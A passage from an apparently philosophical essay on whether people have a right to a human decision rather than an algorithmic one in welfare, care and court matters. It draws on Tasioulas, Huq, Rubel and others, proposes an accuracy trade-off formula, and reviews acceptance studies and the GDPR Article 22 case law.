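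They describe four ways in which an algorithmic system can wrong people, whether or not it harms them.

| Wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Judging people by a procedure they could not reasonably endorse | Tennessee rated a physical education teacher and an art teacher partly on their schools' results in subjects they didn't teach |
| Withholding what people need to understand or contest a result | Loomis could not see how the software had calculated his score |
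| Treating someone only as a member of a group | Loomis argued that the court had sentenced him as a "high risk" type |
| "Agency laundering", or using a system to obscure one's own responsibility | Houston's school district got rid of teachers because of low scores while stressing how rigorous the scoring was |

Whether someone could reasonably endorse a procedure depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges her on things she is responsible for, and how much is at stake. A teacher might accept an unreliable score that only she sees, but not one that can get her fired.

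These are serious wrongs, but an agency could avoid most of them without giving up software. It could publish its formula, let people challenge the result and openly accept responsibility for it. Rubel and colleagues also concede that committees and bureaucracies can wrong people in all four ways. They think software makes matters worse because people trust mathematics too readily, hesitate to criticise what they don't understand, and often can't inspect a commercial product. That is a good argument for open systems, but it does little to support Susienka's claim that even an open and accurate system would deny Jones something.

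### The right to a human decision

Tasioulas thinks people have a right to a human decision in some matters. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, he explains that this means having a person make the decision in the first place, rather than being able to appeal to a person afterwards. He says the right can't cover every decision, and that the difficulty is working out which ones it covers.

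Tasioulas argues that people care about how a decision comes about as well as its result. Someone choosing a husband has a reason to make her own choice even if her parents would choose better. In the interview he adds that people support trial by jury even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts. He disagrees with people who judge a decision only by its result, such as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' do.

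The marriage example doesn't help much here because the woman is choosing about her own life, whereas an official who sets Jones's hours is deciding about someone else's. Juries are a closer comparison. But people may also support juries for their results, since juries protect defendants from the state.

Tasioulas objects to robot judges partly because they can't offer reciprocity or be held to account, and he also doubts that they could justify their decisions with reasons. Reciprocity seems to matter most when a decision condemns someone. A best-interests decision doesn't condemn anybody, so a patient probably loses less than a defendant would if no fellow citizen decides. Reasons and accountability matter in both cases, since Mr James's family could hardly have disputed a decision that nobody would explain. Tasioulas accepts that these considerations don't show that AI could never properly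 replace a judge.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is more sceptical. He considers four possible grounds for the right:

- machines may be less accurate across the whole population;
- people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, and in reasons;
- a machine's decisions may be badly reasoned or insufficiently individual;
- automation may harm people other than the person concerned.

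Susienka cites him as an advocate of the right, but he concludes that none of the four justifies it in general. He would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in every 100 people given a 20 per cent risk have the predicted outcome.

Calibration in that sense is too weak for welfare decisions. A system that gave each of the 100 people with identical records a 2 per cent chance of having nobody to help at home would be perfectly calibrated, and could still leave two of them without care. Those two need a chance to tell someone what the form left out. Huq himself repeats the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one conscientious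 person looked into it. Taylor's case supports a right to have a person check the result, which is less than Tasioulas wants.

Huq also argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem, and that the main question is when people take part. But the timing matters a great deal to Susienka's argument, because a designer who chose the weights two years ago had never heard of Louella Jones and so can't have endorsed the result for her.

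### The people who would decide instead

Tasioulas begins his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The free-born doctor questions the patient and his friends, explains the illness and prescribes nothing without consent. The slave doctor, who treats slaves, rushes between patients and prescribes what he thinks best without listening or explaining. Both doctors are human, and many decisions about benefits and care are more like the slave doctor's.

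Human decisions can also depend heavily on luck. A study that Tasioulas cites found that one judge in the American asylum system admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent, although the system had allocated the cases at random. An applicant who drew the harsher judge got a human decision, but it is hard to believe that both judges gave proper weight to the people in front of them.

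Susienka can answer that an indifferent official fails people too. She says that a life-changing decision about another person should not leave anyone unmoved. On that view, people are entitled to a conscientious human decision, but a law cannot guarantee that an official will be conscientious. It can require the official to meet the person, read the file and give reasons. If an agency provides none of this, its human decisions have little of the value Susienka wants to protect, and people would lose little if accurate software decided instead.

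Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that removing officials' discretion can make citizens freer and more equal, because fewer of them are at another person's mercy. Someone who has faced prejudice from officials all her life might well agree, and Susienka would let her choose an AI judge. But automation also gives power to whoever designs the system, such as the Arkansas officials who set the hours for each tier. Zsolt Kapelner, whose article is summarised in the foreword to the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), accepts that unsupervised algorithms might govern better than a democracy, but thinks they would restrict freedom too much.

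Another reply is that people already depend on processes they can't inspect. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, cites a patient with no medical training who follows medical advice, and a child who keeps away from the stove because her parents told her to. He calls this a "division of deliberative labour" and argues that anyone who refused to take part would achieve much less. This is a good answer to people who object to software only because they can't understand it.

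Ferreira's argument is less helpful to Jones. It assumes that the process works, and Ferreira thinks an inscrutable process can be judged only by its outcomes, which agencies often don't record. His patient can also refuse the advice, whereas Jones couldn't refuse her tier. Ferreira also notes that we can, at least in principle, ask another person for reasons, and that some writers think legal judgements require real understanding.

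### How much accuracy a human decision is worth

Recognition respect can also be a reason to use software. An official who takes Jones seriously as a person will want her to have enough to eat. If the official knows that a program makes far fewer mistakes than she does, but decides the case herself so that a person is morally responsible for the decision, she is putting her own role ahead of Jones's need for food.

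Huq reports that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people decide where to dig, and it found far fewer defective pipes. Residents had more say over the digging, but some of them presumably waited longer for safe water.

Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, but she doesn't say how much better than people it would have to be. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let h be the share of cases that people get wrong and s the share that software gets wrong. Let W be how bad a wrong decision is for the person, and D how bad it is for her that no human being decided. Everyone bears the loss D, but only some people gain from the greater accuracy. Software is better overall when

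h − s > D / W

Suppose that having no human decision-maker is a twentieth as bad as wrongly losing one's care. Software should then replace nurses only if it prevents more than 5 wrong decisions in every 100. If nurses get 12 in 100 wrong, software that gets 9 wrong should not replace them, but software that gets only 4 wrong should.

Nobody knows the ratio of D to W, but researchers could ask people who depend on care how much extra risk of a wrongful cut they would accept to have a person decide. Their answers would probably differ a lot, which is a reason to let them choose, where possible, whether a person or an algorithm decides.

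Higher stakes favour a human decision only if they increase D proportionally more than W. If both double, their ratio stays the same, and so does the required gain in accuracy. Susienka has the gravest decisions in mind, but mistakes also do the most damage there, so high stakes alone don't show that people should make those decisions.

The case for letting people decide is stronger when there is no single right answer. If Tasioulas is right that several options can be equally eligible, software can't improve much on a competent judge who chooses among them, because none of those choices would be a mistake. Then h − s is close to zero, and even a small D is enough. This may be true of some decisions about whether a patient's remaining life is worth the suffering of treatment, but it is not true of whether a woman who can't cook needs someone to make her meals.

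### Advice and final decisions

Susienka's argument allows doctors to take advice from a program. She objects to a doctor who reports a program's conclusion without making it her own. A doctor who considers the program's estimate, makes up her own mind and takes responsibility has borne the moral weight of the decision. Tasioulas's argument is also about software that would replace judges rather than assist them.

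But advice can turn into a decision if nobody dares to reject it. Susienka doubts that officials would often overrule software, and evidence on human review suggests she is sometimes right. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that the people supervising such systems may become "moral crumple zones", people whose main job is to take the blame.

Officials may also want to use the advice to avoid responsibility for a decision. Rubel and colleagues imagine a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid staff with contractors. She hires a consultant she knows will recommend that, then cites his report as the reason. An agency that wanted to cut care hours could use "advisory" software in the same way.

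So it matters less whether an agency calls its software advisory than whether the official could realistically have decided otherwise and can give her own reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in Loomis. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge had independent reasons for it, but ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

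### What people will accept

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried several ways to reduce this aversion, including limiting the machine to advice. Some showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

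Later experiments suggest that how fair people find a machine's decision depends on what the machine does. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap also seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that a machine couldn't understand the person's point of view. If so, many people object for a different reason than Susienka does, and better software might remove their objection.

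Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, as slightly better than that of a New York Times ethics columnist. In the same year, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with the machine's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. These findings are compatible, because someone can rate an answer highly and still not want it to come from a machine. Both studies were about advice, so they show little about whether people would let a machine decide.

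Even if nearly everyone accepted such decisions, that would not make them legitimate. In a 2021 poll that Tasioulas mentions, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. Susienka suspects that mistrust of other people has a lot to do with this result, but losing faith in politicians is not a good reason to trust a program. People may also accept a system because they overestimate its accuracy. And most people who answer a survey about care assessments will never need one, so their approval can't substitute for the approval of those who will.

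The program in Flint suggests that unpopularity doesn't prove a system is illegitimate either. But if a woman feels humiliated because a machine decided who would wash her, an agency that cares about her welfare should count that humiliation as a harm.

### What the law guarantees

In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, observes that most jurisdictions welcome AI for making courts more efficient but strongly resist letting it replace judicial decisions.

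The best-known legal right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. For many people, then, the article works more like the right of appeal that Tasioulas distinguishes from his own proposal.

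The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, because an agency might add a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to lend. Similar reasoning could apply to a score that effectively determines someone's care budget.

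In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator had to weigh the competing interests. Under a rule like this, Loomis would have had a much better chance of learning how his score was calculated.

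In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Among other things, the new text would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances, as long as people can learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rules apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, including health data, so they would apply to most automated assessments of care needs. A patient in David James's condition could not use any of these rights himself, so someone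 else would have to notice the decision and challenge it for him.
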